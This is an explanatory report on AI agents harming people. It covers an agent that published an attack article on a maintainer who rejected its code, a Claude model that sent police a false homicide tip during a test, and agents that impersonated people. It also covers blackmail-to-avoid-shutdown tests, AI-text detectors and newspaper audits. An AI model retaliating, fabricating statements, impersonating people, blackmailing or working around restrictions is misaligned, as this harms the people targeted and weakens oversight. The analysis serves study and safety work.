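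The best-known evidence on whether the agent was acting autonomously is the account's activity record. Using public GitHub data, Shambaugh found that the account had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The pull request, the attack and the apology all fell within that period, and the attack came about eight hours in. In his post on the forensic evidence, he took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

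The 59-hour activity record is good evidence against a lone human impostor, who would have had to go without sleep for two and a half days. But it does little to show whether the agent acted alone or under orders, because someone could have given it an order at any point in those 59 hours. Suppose each of the three explanations starts with a one-in-three chance. The record is about equally likely whether the agent was acting alone or under orders, and perhaps a tenth as likely if a person was doing everything by hand. The odds become 10 to 10 to 1, or roughly 48%, 48% and 5%. So the record could justify Shambaugh's low figure for an impostor, but not his view that autonomous operation is almost four times as likely as an order.

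The speed of the attack has the same limitation as evidence. At 40 words a minute, a human author would need about 28 minutes to type 1,100 words, leaving two minutes of the half-hour for research. A program almost certainly wrote the text, but an operator could have told it to by typing "write a post about this guy" in a few seconds.

Shambaugh's case that the agent acted on its own, rather than at an operator's direction, therefore depends on less direct evidence. The agent apologised and made no further attacks, which would be unusual for an internet troll. Nobody had much reason to expect a quarrel about a charting library to attract attention. The attack also stayed up after the apology. Shambaugh takes this as a sign that no operator was watching, but an operator who enjoyed the attack might also have left it up.

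He also points out that the soul document the operator published matches the one in a post by the agent, apart from a few missing lines at the end, and that the agent had commented that the operator's guidance came only after the incident. These points are weaker than they look because the two accounts are not independent. The operator could post to the same blog and tell the agent what to write. The apostrophes are better evidence, since they are curly in the operator's statement and straight in the agent's posts. This suggests that somebody wrote the statement in a word processor and pasted it in, which supports the view that it had a different author but doesn't show that the author is honest.

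Shambaugh gives several reasons to suspect that the operator ordered the attack. The operator stayed anonymous, was silent for six days and made an apology that Shambaugh found half-hearted. OpenClaw was also fashionable, and an agent that appeared to act on its own would attract attention. An hour or two after the story took off, someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent, which gave its holders a reason to want publicity, but Shambaugh thinks outsiders probably created it.

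One reason to suspect that a person was posing as the agent is that nobody had reported an attack like this before. Shambaugh also cites an early study from Tsinghua University, which estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. But people went to Moltbook to show off their agents, and someone with that aim would have less reason to spend hours fixing small inefficiencies in a charting library.

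Shambaugh divides the 75% scenario into two versions. The operator may have written a combative soul document, making the attack foreseeable, or the agent may have made the document more combative by editing it over time. Misspellings such as "Your a scientific programming God!" look human, while other lines read like generated text. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and the line about free speech first appeared. But the document included an instruction for the agent to inform its user of any change, so if the agent obeyed, the operator had a chance to find out.

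### The missing log

No outsider has seen a full log of what the agent received and produced, and nobody has publicly confirmed who the operator is. An economist might object that a claim carries little weight when the speaker has nothing to lose by lying. Daniel Feenberg put the objection more simply in a comment under Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026): "We don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt." He compared AI to a typewriter, which cannot take responsibility for what someone types on it.

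The typewriter comparison assumes the answer, since an agent, unlike a typewriter, can look up a stranger's work history while its owner is asleep. But Feenberg is right about the evidence, because everything known about the operator's part comes from the operator or from an account the operator controlled. Some published descriptions reflect this doubt. The AI Incident Database's own entry uses "allegedly", and its copy of a report in The Register is titled *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026).

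A complete log of the operator's messages, with timestamps, and of each version of the soul document could settle most of the question. If it showed no message in the half-hour between the closing of the request and the article's publication, and no earlier instruction to retaliate, the second explanation would be almost ruled out. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked for the history of the soul document. The companies whose models the agent used may hold parts of the record, but no single company would have all of it because the operator kept switching between them.

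Without the log, the 75% estimate is one careful person's judgement. It seems reasonable to think autonomous operation is the most likely explanation, but a reader could put its probability at 50% without ignoring any evidence.

### The same article written in three ways

Three different sequences of events could have put the same 1,100 words on the same blog at the same minute. The agent might have done everything while its operator slept. The operator might have read that the request had been closed, lost their temper and ordered the agent to expose Shambaugh. Or a rejected programmer might have written the article with a chatbot's help and invented MJ Rathbun to hide behind.

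The article is equally unfair under all three explanations. Its claim about the 36% is just as misleading, and a future employer who searches for Shambaugh's name finds the same page. Shambaugh therefore considers the exact explanation relatively unimportant. He writes that whether the threat comes from a few people with many agents or from badly supervised agents is "a distinction with little difference".

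But the blame differs in each case. The operator who ordered the attack meant to hurt someone. The sleeping operator did not, but was careless, perhaps even reckless, in giving a program a blog, a combative character and permission to act without asking. The rejected programmer is guilty of ordinary harassment and of deceiving readers about who is attacking whom. The operator who ordered the attack also deceives readers, by letting them think the agent acted alone.

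The term "hit piece" is also harder to apply if the agent acted on its own, since no person may have intended to damage anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether a program can intend anything, but the term can be used here without settling that, because the agent's second post describes the article as a takedown and a counterattack, and the article's content fits that description.

The possible explanations differ most in the remedies they require. If agents attack people without orders, even well-meaning operators need approval steps, and developers need to train models not to respond to setbacks this way. Shambaugh wrote that software of this kind was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. If there were 300,000 such agents and one in 10,000 attacked somebody in a given month, there would be 30 attacks a month with no malicious person behind any of them. If agents attack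 only on orders, the number of attacks depends on how many people want to order one. Approval steps wouldn't help, because the operator would approve the attack. It would help more if models refused such orders and victims could find out who gave them. If an impostor was responsible, we would learn very little about AI agents from the incident, since a person could do the same with a false name and a chatbot.

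### How readers reacted

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. He noticed that these comments usually appeared where someone had linked directly to the agent's blog, and less often where people had read his own account or the full GitHub discussion.

This is weak evidence of how persuasive the article was. Shambaugh didn't publish a count, and as the target he may have remembered hostile comments more easily. People who comment are a small and unusual share of readers, and some of the commenters may have been bots. The difference between the two groups of readers is more interesting, but people who share an AI agent's blog may already like AI agents more. A fair test would randomly assign readers to one text or the other, as Goldstein and colleagues did with propaganda.

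People can also side with the agent without believing its false statements. One person commented on Shambaugh's second post that he could have avoided the drama by rejecting the code for its performance problems rather than because of who wrote it. Someone can agree, and think that projects should judge code purely on quality, without believing the agent's claims about Shambaugh's insecurity.

Shambaugh's reputation seems to have survived. He says he was unusually well prepared because he already knew how these agents worked, had removed his personal details from data brokers, and had time to publish a reply the next day. Someone without these advantages might discover such an article only after losing a job offer.

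### A false tip to the police

The missing log is less of a problem in a later case, because the company running the agent had also developed the model. On July 18, 2026, during an automated test by Anthropic, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) presents the false tip as one of several kinds of behaviour the company had found in its tests and internal work.

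Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's instructions, which were to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms in general. One page was about a killing and had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page did not describe a suspect.

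The police website marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs 72 days later, on September 28. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company told the police on October 7, the Wednesday before its announcement. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

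The tip differed from a hit piece in that it named no suspect, expressed no grievance, and went to a police department instead of the public. It could still have done harm by sending detectives to look for a witness who did not exist. If the page had named a suspect, the same habit of filling in a form with whatever seemed to fit might have produced a false accusation against a real person.

According to the operator in Shambaugh's case and Anthropic in this one, nobody had told the model to do the harmful thing. The written limits in both cases also failed to cover it. Haiku's instructions covered purchases and passwords, but whoever wrote them had apparently not thought about witness statements. A list of forbidden actions will always miss some. A rule that a person must approve anything sent to an outsider would have covered both the tip and the blog post, but it would also have made a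 large automated test very slow.

Anthropic says that most of the behaviours in its report are forms of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. MJ Rathbun's attack fits that description better than the police tip does. When a maintainer blocked its task, the agent tried to pressure him. Haiku met no obstacle and carried out a task that nobody should have given it on that page.

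Anthropic's account also comes from an interested party, since the company both ran the test and reported on it. But Anthropic is an identifiable company with logs that a court could request, and the police found the tip in their own records. MJ Rathbun's operator is anonymous, and no such records support their account.

### Later cases and tests of current models

It is unclear how often agents have attacked people since February. On November 14, Matias (2026) asked on the social network Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and linked to Shambaugh's first post. He expected both deliberate and unintended harassment to become more common. Victims may not know that an agent was responsible. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an AI agent, but an agent whose operator wanted to hide could pose as an angry customer or a former colleague.

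Other incidents in 2026 involved agents pretending to be people. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. In May some of them began editing under what looked like an administrator's name, with one Latin letter replaced by a nearly identical Cyrillic one. In a separate incident, agents in security tests by Britain's AI Security Institute created false human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. Moody doesn't report that any of these agents published an attack on anyone, but the administrator could have been blamed for edits he never made.

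Anthropic has also tested whether a model will blackmail a person who stands in its way. In invented scenarios in 2025, which the company called contrived, models threatened to reveal an extramarital affair to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against this behaviour in the original tests. *'Maybe me too'* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers the company's later findings on the cause, and its headline describes Claude as having learned to blackmail from online stories about "evil" AI.

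A similar explanation could apply to MJ Rathbun. Programmers have long written furious blog posts about maintainers who rejected their work, and the internet text used to train the model probably included many of them. A commenter on Shambaugh's site argued that the agent had no feelings to hurt and was responding as it had seen others respond. If so, better results on blackmail may not carry over to attack articles, because the model would be imitating a different and much more ordinary kind of human behaviour.

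Shambaugh wrote in February that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an article if asked on their own websites. Another commenter replied that nobody would ask for a hit piece in those words. They would ask for an emotional response to discrimination, and the model might not flag that request as a problem. A refusal in a chat window also doesn't show what an agent will do in a 59-hour session where, if the operator is right, nobody asked for the article.

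A more useful test would give an agent a coding task, a blog and a soul document like MJ Rathbun's, have a simulated maintainer reject its work, and count how often the agent publishes something about the maintainer. Researchers could remove one line of the document at a time to see whether "Don't stand down" has more effect than the line containing "God". They would need many runs, because if an agent published no attacks in 300 attempts, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below 1% (by the usual rule of thumb, three divided by the number of attempts). If 300,000 agents each faced one rejection, a rate just under 1% would still produce almost 3,000 articles.

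## Detecting machine-written articles, and what detection can prove

A reader of an attack like the one on Scott Shambaugh may want to know whether a machine wrote it, whether it is true, who published it and whether anyone meant harm. A detector, which is software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, can help answer only the first question, although people often treat its result as if it settled all four.

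A detector can indicate whether software wrote an article, but not whether the article is true. Software wrote the Associated Press's accurate item on Apple's profits, while the false report about the Alabama basketball player came from conventional reporting. If a person made up DC Weekly's story about Zelenskyy's yachts, a detector could have classified the site's most damaging falsehood as human-written while flagging thousands of its ordinary rewrites.

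An editor who doubts a quotation can check it against a recording or transcript. To find out who published an article, investigators need payment records, site registrations or account logs, such as the activity record in the Shambaugh case. Establishing intent usually requires private messages or instructions. A high detector score can be a good reason to start looking for this evidence, especially if the article has a human byline.

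### How the methods work

To train a classifier, developers collect texts by people and by language models, then adjust a neural network until it can tell them apart. Pangram, a commercial detector, works this way. According to Epoch AI, a research group that has tested several detectors, Pangram's developer also uses "hard-negative mining": finding human-written texts that the program mislabels as machine-written and training it further on similar ones.

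Pangram splits a long text into sections and judges each one separately. NeurIPS, an AI conference that ran the software on papers submitted in 2026, explains that a section counts as AI-generated if the estimated probability that it contains generated text is above 0.75. The overall score is the percentage of sections that count as AI-generated. A score of 100% therefore doesn't mean that a machine wrote every word, since an article could get that score with only one generated paragraph in each section.

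Statistical tests, which don't need a collection of machine-written examples, pass a text through a language model and record how probable each word was, given the words before it. If the text has *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is the exponential of −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*N*. For example, a text in which every word had a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Generated text tends to have low perplexity because models mostly choose likely words.

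Perplexity alone is a poor test because the subject affects it too. A generated story about a beekeeping astronaut contains more surprising words than a human-written weather report. Binoculars, a free detector, corrects for this with a second language model. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) explains that the program divides the text's perplexity by its "cross-perplexity", which measures how well one model predicts what the other would write next at each point. An odd subject tends to raise both numbers, so the ratio changes less than either. Binoculars flags texts with a low ratio.

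Statistical tests can wrongly flag human writing as machine-written if it was in a model's training data, because the model can easily predict that text. The computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch explains this in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). It may be why a detector labeled a passage from a 2019 book by the science blogger Janelle Shane as machine-written with 98.7% confidence. Newspaper archives are also common training material, so a reporter's old articles could be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

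A model's developer can add a watermark to text while the model is writing it. Google's SynthID-Text does this by slightly biasing the choice of words. In a simplified version, the model draws two candidates for the next word according to its usual probabilities. A secret key, combined with the preceding words, gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1 that looks random, and the model uses the candidate with the higher score.

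In ordinary text, about half the words would score 1. In watermarked text, about three-quarters would, because a word scores 0 only if both candidates did, which happens a quarter of the time. A 400-word watermarked article would therefore have about 300 words that score 1, compared with about 200 in an ordinary article. The number in ordinary text would typically vary by only about 10, so anyone with the key could identify the watermarked article with near certainty. The real system puts more candidates through several rounds of this contest.

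The watermark is weaker where only one word would fit, as in a name or a date, because both candidates are then the same. Thorough rewording can also remove it. Its main limitation for catching deceptive articles is that the developer has to cooperate. People can run a model without a watermark on their own computers, so the absence of a watermark is very little evidence of who wrote an article.

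People with enough practice can also recognise generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, tested this on 300 articles. Half came from American publications such as the Associated Press and National Geographic. A language model wrote the other half, each from the title and subtitle of one of the originals and at about the same length.

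In the first round of 60 articles, four readers who did not use language models for writing did no better than chance. They caught 57% of the generated articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human-written ones. Five readers who often used the models for writing caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 3%. The majority vote of these five misclassified only one of all 300 articles. They had received no training or feedback, but they knew which words and phrases the models overused. The inexperienced readers treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, which would make most news reports look suspicious.

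A single experienced reader is much less reliable than the vote of all five. One of the five missed 25 of the 30 articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and missed all 30 in the last round, when the articles were also written to look human. Another wrongly flagged seven of the 30 human-written articles in that round. The researchers paid each reader $2 per article, so five readers would cost $10. That is cheap for checking an article before making a serious accusation, but expensive for screening everything a newspaper receives.

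### Error rates on plain text

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly flags as machine-written. In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Pangram reports that its own detector's rate is about 1 in 10,000 overall and 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) for news articles.

Independent tests also find low false-positive rates for the best commercial detectors, but their samples are too small to confirm a figure like that. Epoch AI ran versions from June 2026 on 495 passages of blogging, fiction and scientific writing from before 2022. Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, flagged none of them, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero also made no mistakes on 200 human-written texts. With no errors in 495 passages, the true rate is probably below about 0.6% (three divided by 495), and with none in 200 texts, it is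 probably below 1.5%.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) includes 300 human-written news articles in a larger test of detectors. It reports false positive rates on news of 0.08% for Pangram, 0.26% for Originality.ai and 1% for GPTZero. An older open-source classifier wrongly flagged 78%, so using an unfamiliar free tool may be worse than using none. One error in 300 articles would be 0.33%, so Pangram's 0.08% is presumably an average over comparisons with the four language models in the test, and may come from a single article. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the same texts they tested it on, which makes every detector look more accurate than it is.

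Pangram did worse on the articles in the reading experiment, wrongly flagging three of the 150 written by people. The table shows the share of generated articles each method caught, for three of the five rounds, and its false positive rate over all five.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro, made to look human | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five experienced readers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
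| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 90% | 2% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 60% | 7% | 1.3% |

These results date from January 2025, and the companies have updated their products since. Three errors in 150 articles is also a small number for estimating an error rate. But the articles came from well-known American publications, where wrongly flagging an article as AI-written could seriously harm a reporter, and the 2% error rate is two thousand times the company's figure for news.

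### Imitated, reworded and edited text

Detectors now catch nearly everything that a model writes from a simple request. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all 297 such passages, GPTZero missed two and Originality.ai missed one. The researchers also gave the models five passages by a particular author and asked for something in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific writing was the hardest to catch, and the test did not include news. A propagandist could imitate a real columnist by supplying examples in the same way.

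Tools called humanisers reword generated text so that detectors will classify it as human writing. Jabarian and Imas found that one of them, StealthGPT, made GPTZero miss about half or more of the passages in most categories, while Pangram still caught most of them. A year later, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reported that Pangram and GPTZero each missed at least 96% of machine-written versions of scientific abstracts after a different tool, Undetectable AI, had reworded them. Anyone relying on a detector needs to know how it performs against the newest humanisers, but published tests are usually months behind.

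Wang and colleagues tested Binoculars and a similar detector on official American texts rewritten by 2026 models. They measured the chance that a detector gives a machine-written text a more suspicious score than a human-written one, so guessing would give 50%. The two detectors scored 37% and 39%, which means they usually rated the human originals as more machine-like. The researchers had asked the models to rewrite human originals in exaggerated "AI" prose, so the result may not apply to articles that a model writes from scratch. In an earlier benchmark they cite, the same two detectors caught 91–94% of directly generated text but only 15–31% of human text that a model had rewritten.

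Rewording an article to avoid detection can make it false. Wang and colleagues tested 11 commercial humanisers on texts containing 15 passages in quotation marks, six of which were statements by named people in news articles. No tool kept more than four of the 15 passages word for word, and every tool changed or dropped some numbers. A program checked the results and two AI systems validated the checks, without human reviewers, but changes to quotations are fairly easy to detect automatically. Somebody who humanises an article about a court case could therefore turn accurate quotations into invented ones, and detectors would be less likely to flag the new version.

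Light editing by a model causes the opposite problem. Karr and colleagues had a model improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions of abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither had flagged any of the 2013–15 originals. One could call these flags correct, because a model chose the final wording, or wrong, because researchers had done the work and written the first draft. The prompt asked for more than grammar corrections, so the results probably overstate the risk to someone who uses a model only to correct grammar.

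A detector's percentage does not necessarily measure how much the model contributed. Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) describes a test of Turnitin, a detector that universities use, on 81 essays. The test suggested that Turnitin may overstate light AI use and understate heavy use. Pangram did better in a test of academic papers that NPR describes, correctly identifying AI use in 37 of 40 papers that combined human and generated text. Even so, a reporter who used a chatbot to shorten three paragraphs could get the same score as one who had it invent three paragraphs.

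### How many flags are right

A low false positive rate doesn't guarantee that most flags are right, because that also depends on what share of the articles are machine-written. Suppose a newspaper group runs 10,000 articles through a detector that catches 95% of machine-written articles and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones.

| | If 9% are machine-written | If 1% are machine-written |
|---|---|---|
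| Machine-written articles | 900 | 100 |
| Correct flags (95% of these) | 855 | 95 |
| Human-written articles | 9,100 | 9,900 |
| False flags (1% of these) | 91 | 99 |
| Total flags | 946 | 194 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 49% |

The detector has the same error rates in both cases. When machine-written articles are rare, there are many more human-written ones for it to flag by mistake, so slightly more than half of its flags are false. With a false positive rate of 0.1% instead of 1%, about 91% of the flags would be right even if only 1% of the articles were machine-written.

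An editor judging a flagged article has to consider how likely AI use was without the flag. That chance might be one in 500 for a columnist whose drafts the editor has read for twenty years, and one in three for an unsolicited article from a stranger. With the detector in the table, a flag would raise the probability to about 16% for the columnist and 98% for the stranger. The starting figures are guesses, and an editor who is too suspicious of newcomers will also be too confident in flags against them.

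Totals are more reliable than individual flags because an estimate of the total can correct for the detector's errors. If the same detector flagged 9.1% of a large collection, the true share would be (9.1 − 1) / (95 − 1), or about 8.6%. The flagged share would be only slightly too high, even though about one flag in ten would be wrong.

### The audit of 1,500 American newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of generated text in the American press. The researchers collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June 15 and September 15, 2025. They started with 6,175 newspaper websites, kept those with a working RSS feed (a list of new articles that software can read), and downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each about twice a week. They then used the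 detector Pangram to label every article as human-written, AI-generated or mixed (partly human-written and partly AI-generated).

Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, or 9.1% in total. The rate was 1.7% at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Most of the smaller papers were well below that average, and half were under 3%, but a minority with very high shares pulled up the mean. Rates also varied widely by owner. They were above 15% at Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media and below 1% at Hearst. One newspaper, the Argonaut, was entirely AI-generated and had invented reporters.

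Weather stories were flagged at the highest rate, about 28%. Some of these may come from the older kind of automation, since Russell and colleagues mention highly templated weather and sports reports among the flagged articles. Crime and justice stories, where a mistake about a name does the most damage, had a below-average rate of 5.2%. But they made up about 11% of the collection, so roughly 1,000 of them were flagged in three months.

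The detector flagged 31% of non-English articles, most of which were in Spanish, compared with 8% of English articles. Machine translation probably doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 translate 300 English articles into 12 languages, translation removed flags more often than it created them. A newspaper that publishes machine translations of human articles may therefore escape detection.

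### Opinion pages and disclosure

The audit also covered 44,803 opinion pieces published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between August 2022 and September 2025. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of these papers' opinion pieces and 0.7% of their other articles, a ratio of 6.4. The gap was much wider at The Washington Post (5.5% against 0.6%) than at The New York Times (2.9% against 1.8%). About 86% of the flagged articles in both groups were mixed, not fully generated.

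Guest writers account for most of the difference. Politicians, executives and scientists had the highest rates, while regular columnists were below 0.5%. Russell and colleagues suggest that guests lack the support and editing that a newsroom gives its staff. Some prominent guests probably also have assistants who draft for them, so a senator's column may be flagged because an aide used a chatbot without the senator's knowledge.

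The researchers then looked for any mention of AI in 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven disclosed its use. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy allowing some use of AI, two banned it, and the researchers found no public policy for the other 186. A few of the articles may have been flagged wrongly and had nothing to disclose, and others may have used AI only for light editing, but these possibilities don't come close to explaining why 193 articles had no disclosure.

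### Can one detector support the 9% figure?

Nearly every number in the audit depends on Pangram, and Pangram Labs employees helped write the study. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth counts four of them as co-authors and criticises the company's chief executive for using the results to urge publishers to police AI-generated content. As with NewsGuard's count of content farms, Pangram Labs' commercial interest is a reason to look for checks that don't rely on its own accuracy figures.

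The best such check uses old articles. ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so opinion pieces from before December 2022 should contain almost no generated text. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 (0.1%), including those it labeled mixed. At that rate, about one in 45 of the opinion pieces flagged in the summer of 2025 would be false positives, compared with about one in seven of the three papers' other flagged articles from those months. The contrast between opinion and news is therefore real, and possibly a little larger than 6.4 to 1.

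The audit has less evidence about small local papers, which may differ from famous opinion pages. The researchers collected 20,132 articles by ten reporters who had several flagged articles in 2025. Pangram flagged almost none of their work from before ChatGPT and 40% of their work from 2025, so an unusual personal style is unlikely to have caused the flags. But the researchers picked these reporters because their articles had been flagged, and ten people cannot represent 1,500 newspapers.

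The "mixed" label is the weakest part of the 9.1% figure. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram's "AI" label had a low false positive rate on student essays from before ChatGPT, but that the rate was much higher when "mixed" labels counted too. A "mixed" label can also be correct even if the reporter didn't use AI. In one Calexico Chronicle article, Pangram labeled the reporter's text human and a source's long quotation AI-generated, probably because the source had used a chatbot to write the statement.

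Russell and colleagues compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 articles, half of which Pangram had labelled human-written and half AI-generated. The detectors agreed on 88%, but GPTZero judged 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated to be human-written. The comparison also left out mixed articles, where disagreement is probably more common. Counting only fully generated articles, and assuming that GPTZero would confirm 78% of them, as it did in the sample, lowers the total from 9.1% to about 4%.

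The 4% is a cautious estimate, because GPTZero also misses some generated text. Even if Pangram's false positive rate were 2%, as in the reading experiment, the corrected figure would be about 7.6%, assuming it catches 95% of machine-written articles. Humanised articles would raise the true figure. It seems safe to say that between 4% and 10% of the articles in the collection contained generated text in the summer of 2025. The figure for all American newspapers could be different, since three-quarters of the websites on the original list dropped out.

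### Did AI cause the errors in flagged articles?

In the audit's most worrying result, the researchers found at least one "hallucination" in 41 of 100 articles labelled AI-generated and in 5 of 100 labelled human-written. In an article on a county board meeting, most of the quotations did not match the transcript. In another, a newspaper describing its own history wrote that it printed five days a week, when it printed two. For the human-written articles, "hallucination" can only mean an ordinary factual error.

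With samples of 100, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 20. The difference is far too large to be chance, but that doesn't show that AI caused it. A small newspaper with one overworked editor may both use more AI and make more mistakes of every kind. The study doesn't describe matching the two groups by newspaper, topic or length, or hiding the labels from the fact-checkers. A checker who knows that a model probably wrote an article may look harder for errors.

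Differences between newspapers are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Suppose AI has no effect on errors, and hasty newspapers get something wrong in half their articles while careful ones do in 4%. To produce the gap, about 80% of the AI-labelled articles would have to come from hasty newspapers, compared with 2% of the human-written ones. Such a sharp division is hard to believe when most articles at small papers are human-written. There is also good evidence from elsewhere that models make up quotations. Hagar and colleagues found them in answers from tools that had been given the source documents.

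AI probably caused a large part of the difference, but nobody can tell from these 200 articles how much. A better test would compare flagged and unflagged articles by the same reporters on similar subjects, using checkers who don't know which articles were flagged. It could start with the ten reporters' articles from before and after ChatGPT. A newsroom could get stronger evidence by randomly assigning AI help to half its routine stories and checking them all before publication.

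The result also doesn't show whether a particular flagged article is accurate. If the 41% figure is right, the checkers found no errors in 59% of fully generated articles. An editor who receives a flagged article about a councillor still has to check its claims.

### Writers wrongly accused of using AI

Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than twenty years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it as machine-written. McGraw told NPR that she had written it all herself. The client hired someone else but said the decision was based on experience and fit, not the detectors. McGraw now avoids certain words and sometimes leaves out commas to make her writing look more human, and she misses using dashes. A detector can therefore make a writer's work worse even if no one proves the writer used AI.

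In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (July 2026), deBoer described how a reader had accused him of using AI in an essay about a year old. Pangram rated a passage of about 300 words as 100% AI-written, with high confidence. When he submitted the whole essay of about 5,000 words, including that passage, Pangram rated it 100% human-written, also with high confidence. He could also break the flagged passage into pieces that Pangram rated as human. Outsiders have only his word that he wrote the passage, but at least one of the two confident results must be wrong.

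His case also illustrates a problem with searching a writer's work for something to accuse them of. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one passage in 1,000, and a hostile reader tests 1,000 passages from a columnist's archive. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The reader can then post that result and leave out the other 999. An error rate that seems negligible for one article gives little protection to someone who has published 300,000 words if a hostile reader tests them all.

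A public accusation that a journalist had a chatbot write an article could itself become a hit piece. It amounts to a claim of professional dishonesty, and a screenshot of a detector score makes it look like established fact. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warned in a statement quoted by NPR that an author can lose a contract and a reputation over a false positive. University of Florida (2026) researchers concluded that commercial detectors are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". That seems too harsh for a first screening of plain text, where the best detectors rarely err, but it is right about using a score alone to punish someone.

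### What an editor needs besides a score

Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, any AI use the writer has disclosed, and the writer's explanation of the work. A revision history that grows over several days, with false starts and rearranged paragraphs, is good evidence of human writing, though not conclusive, since someone can retype a chatbot's answer slowly. A single large paste is weak evidence of AI writing, since many people write in one program and paste into another.

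For journalism, reporting records are more useful than drafts. A writer who interviewed a wedding officiant should have a phone number, an email or a recording, and an editor can call the officiant. This check would have exposed "Margaux Blanchard" however human her prose looked. It would also clear an honest reporter whose plain style triggered a detector. Russell and colleagues suggest that reporters keep notes or logs of their AI use as they write, so that an editor can see whether a model corrected the grammar or supplied the facts.

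Sometimes the text itself contains evidence of machine writing. DC Weekly published its model's notes about its instructions, which no false positive could explain. An invented quotation or a town that does not exist is also stronger evidence than a detector's score, although people invent things too. Without such evidence, an editor can run the complete article through a second detector, preferably one that works differently, and ask several experienced readers for their opinion. Two detectors trained on similar examples may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

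The amount of evidence should depend on what the editor intends to do. Declining an unsolicited article takes very little evidence, because editors turn down good work every day without giving a reason. Neil Clarke, who publishes the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, told NPR that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." An editor who wants to dismiss a reporter or name one in public needs records that would persuade someone who had never seen the detector's score, and should let the reporter answer first. An editor worried about a false statement in an article already online can check and correct it the same day, without first finding out whether a machine wrote the article.

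## Who is liable when generated text defames someone

To get compensation for a false statement, and not just a correction, a person must identify a person or company that published it and, in the United States, prove that the publisher was at fault. Both are harder when a language model generated the text and nobody read it before it was published.

The best-known American lawsuits are about answers that a chatbot or search engine gave users, not published articles. They matter for journalism because reporters copy such answers into their stories and because courts would have to apply the same concepts to a generated article.

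### Three lawsuits at different stages

When a judge denies a motion to dismiss, the ruling doesn't confirm any of the plaintiff's factual allegations. The defendant's argument in such a motion is that the plaintiff would lose even if the allegations were all true, so the judge assumes that they are. Summary judgment comes later, after discovery, in which each side hands over documents and answers questions under oath. The judge then decides whether there is enough evidence to need a trial.

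The case of Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, reached summary judgment. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT answered that Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Haynes Boone explain that nobody had accused him of this and that he had no part in the lawsuit. Riehl, who was on the foundation's board, worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog.

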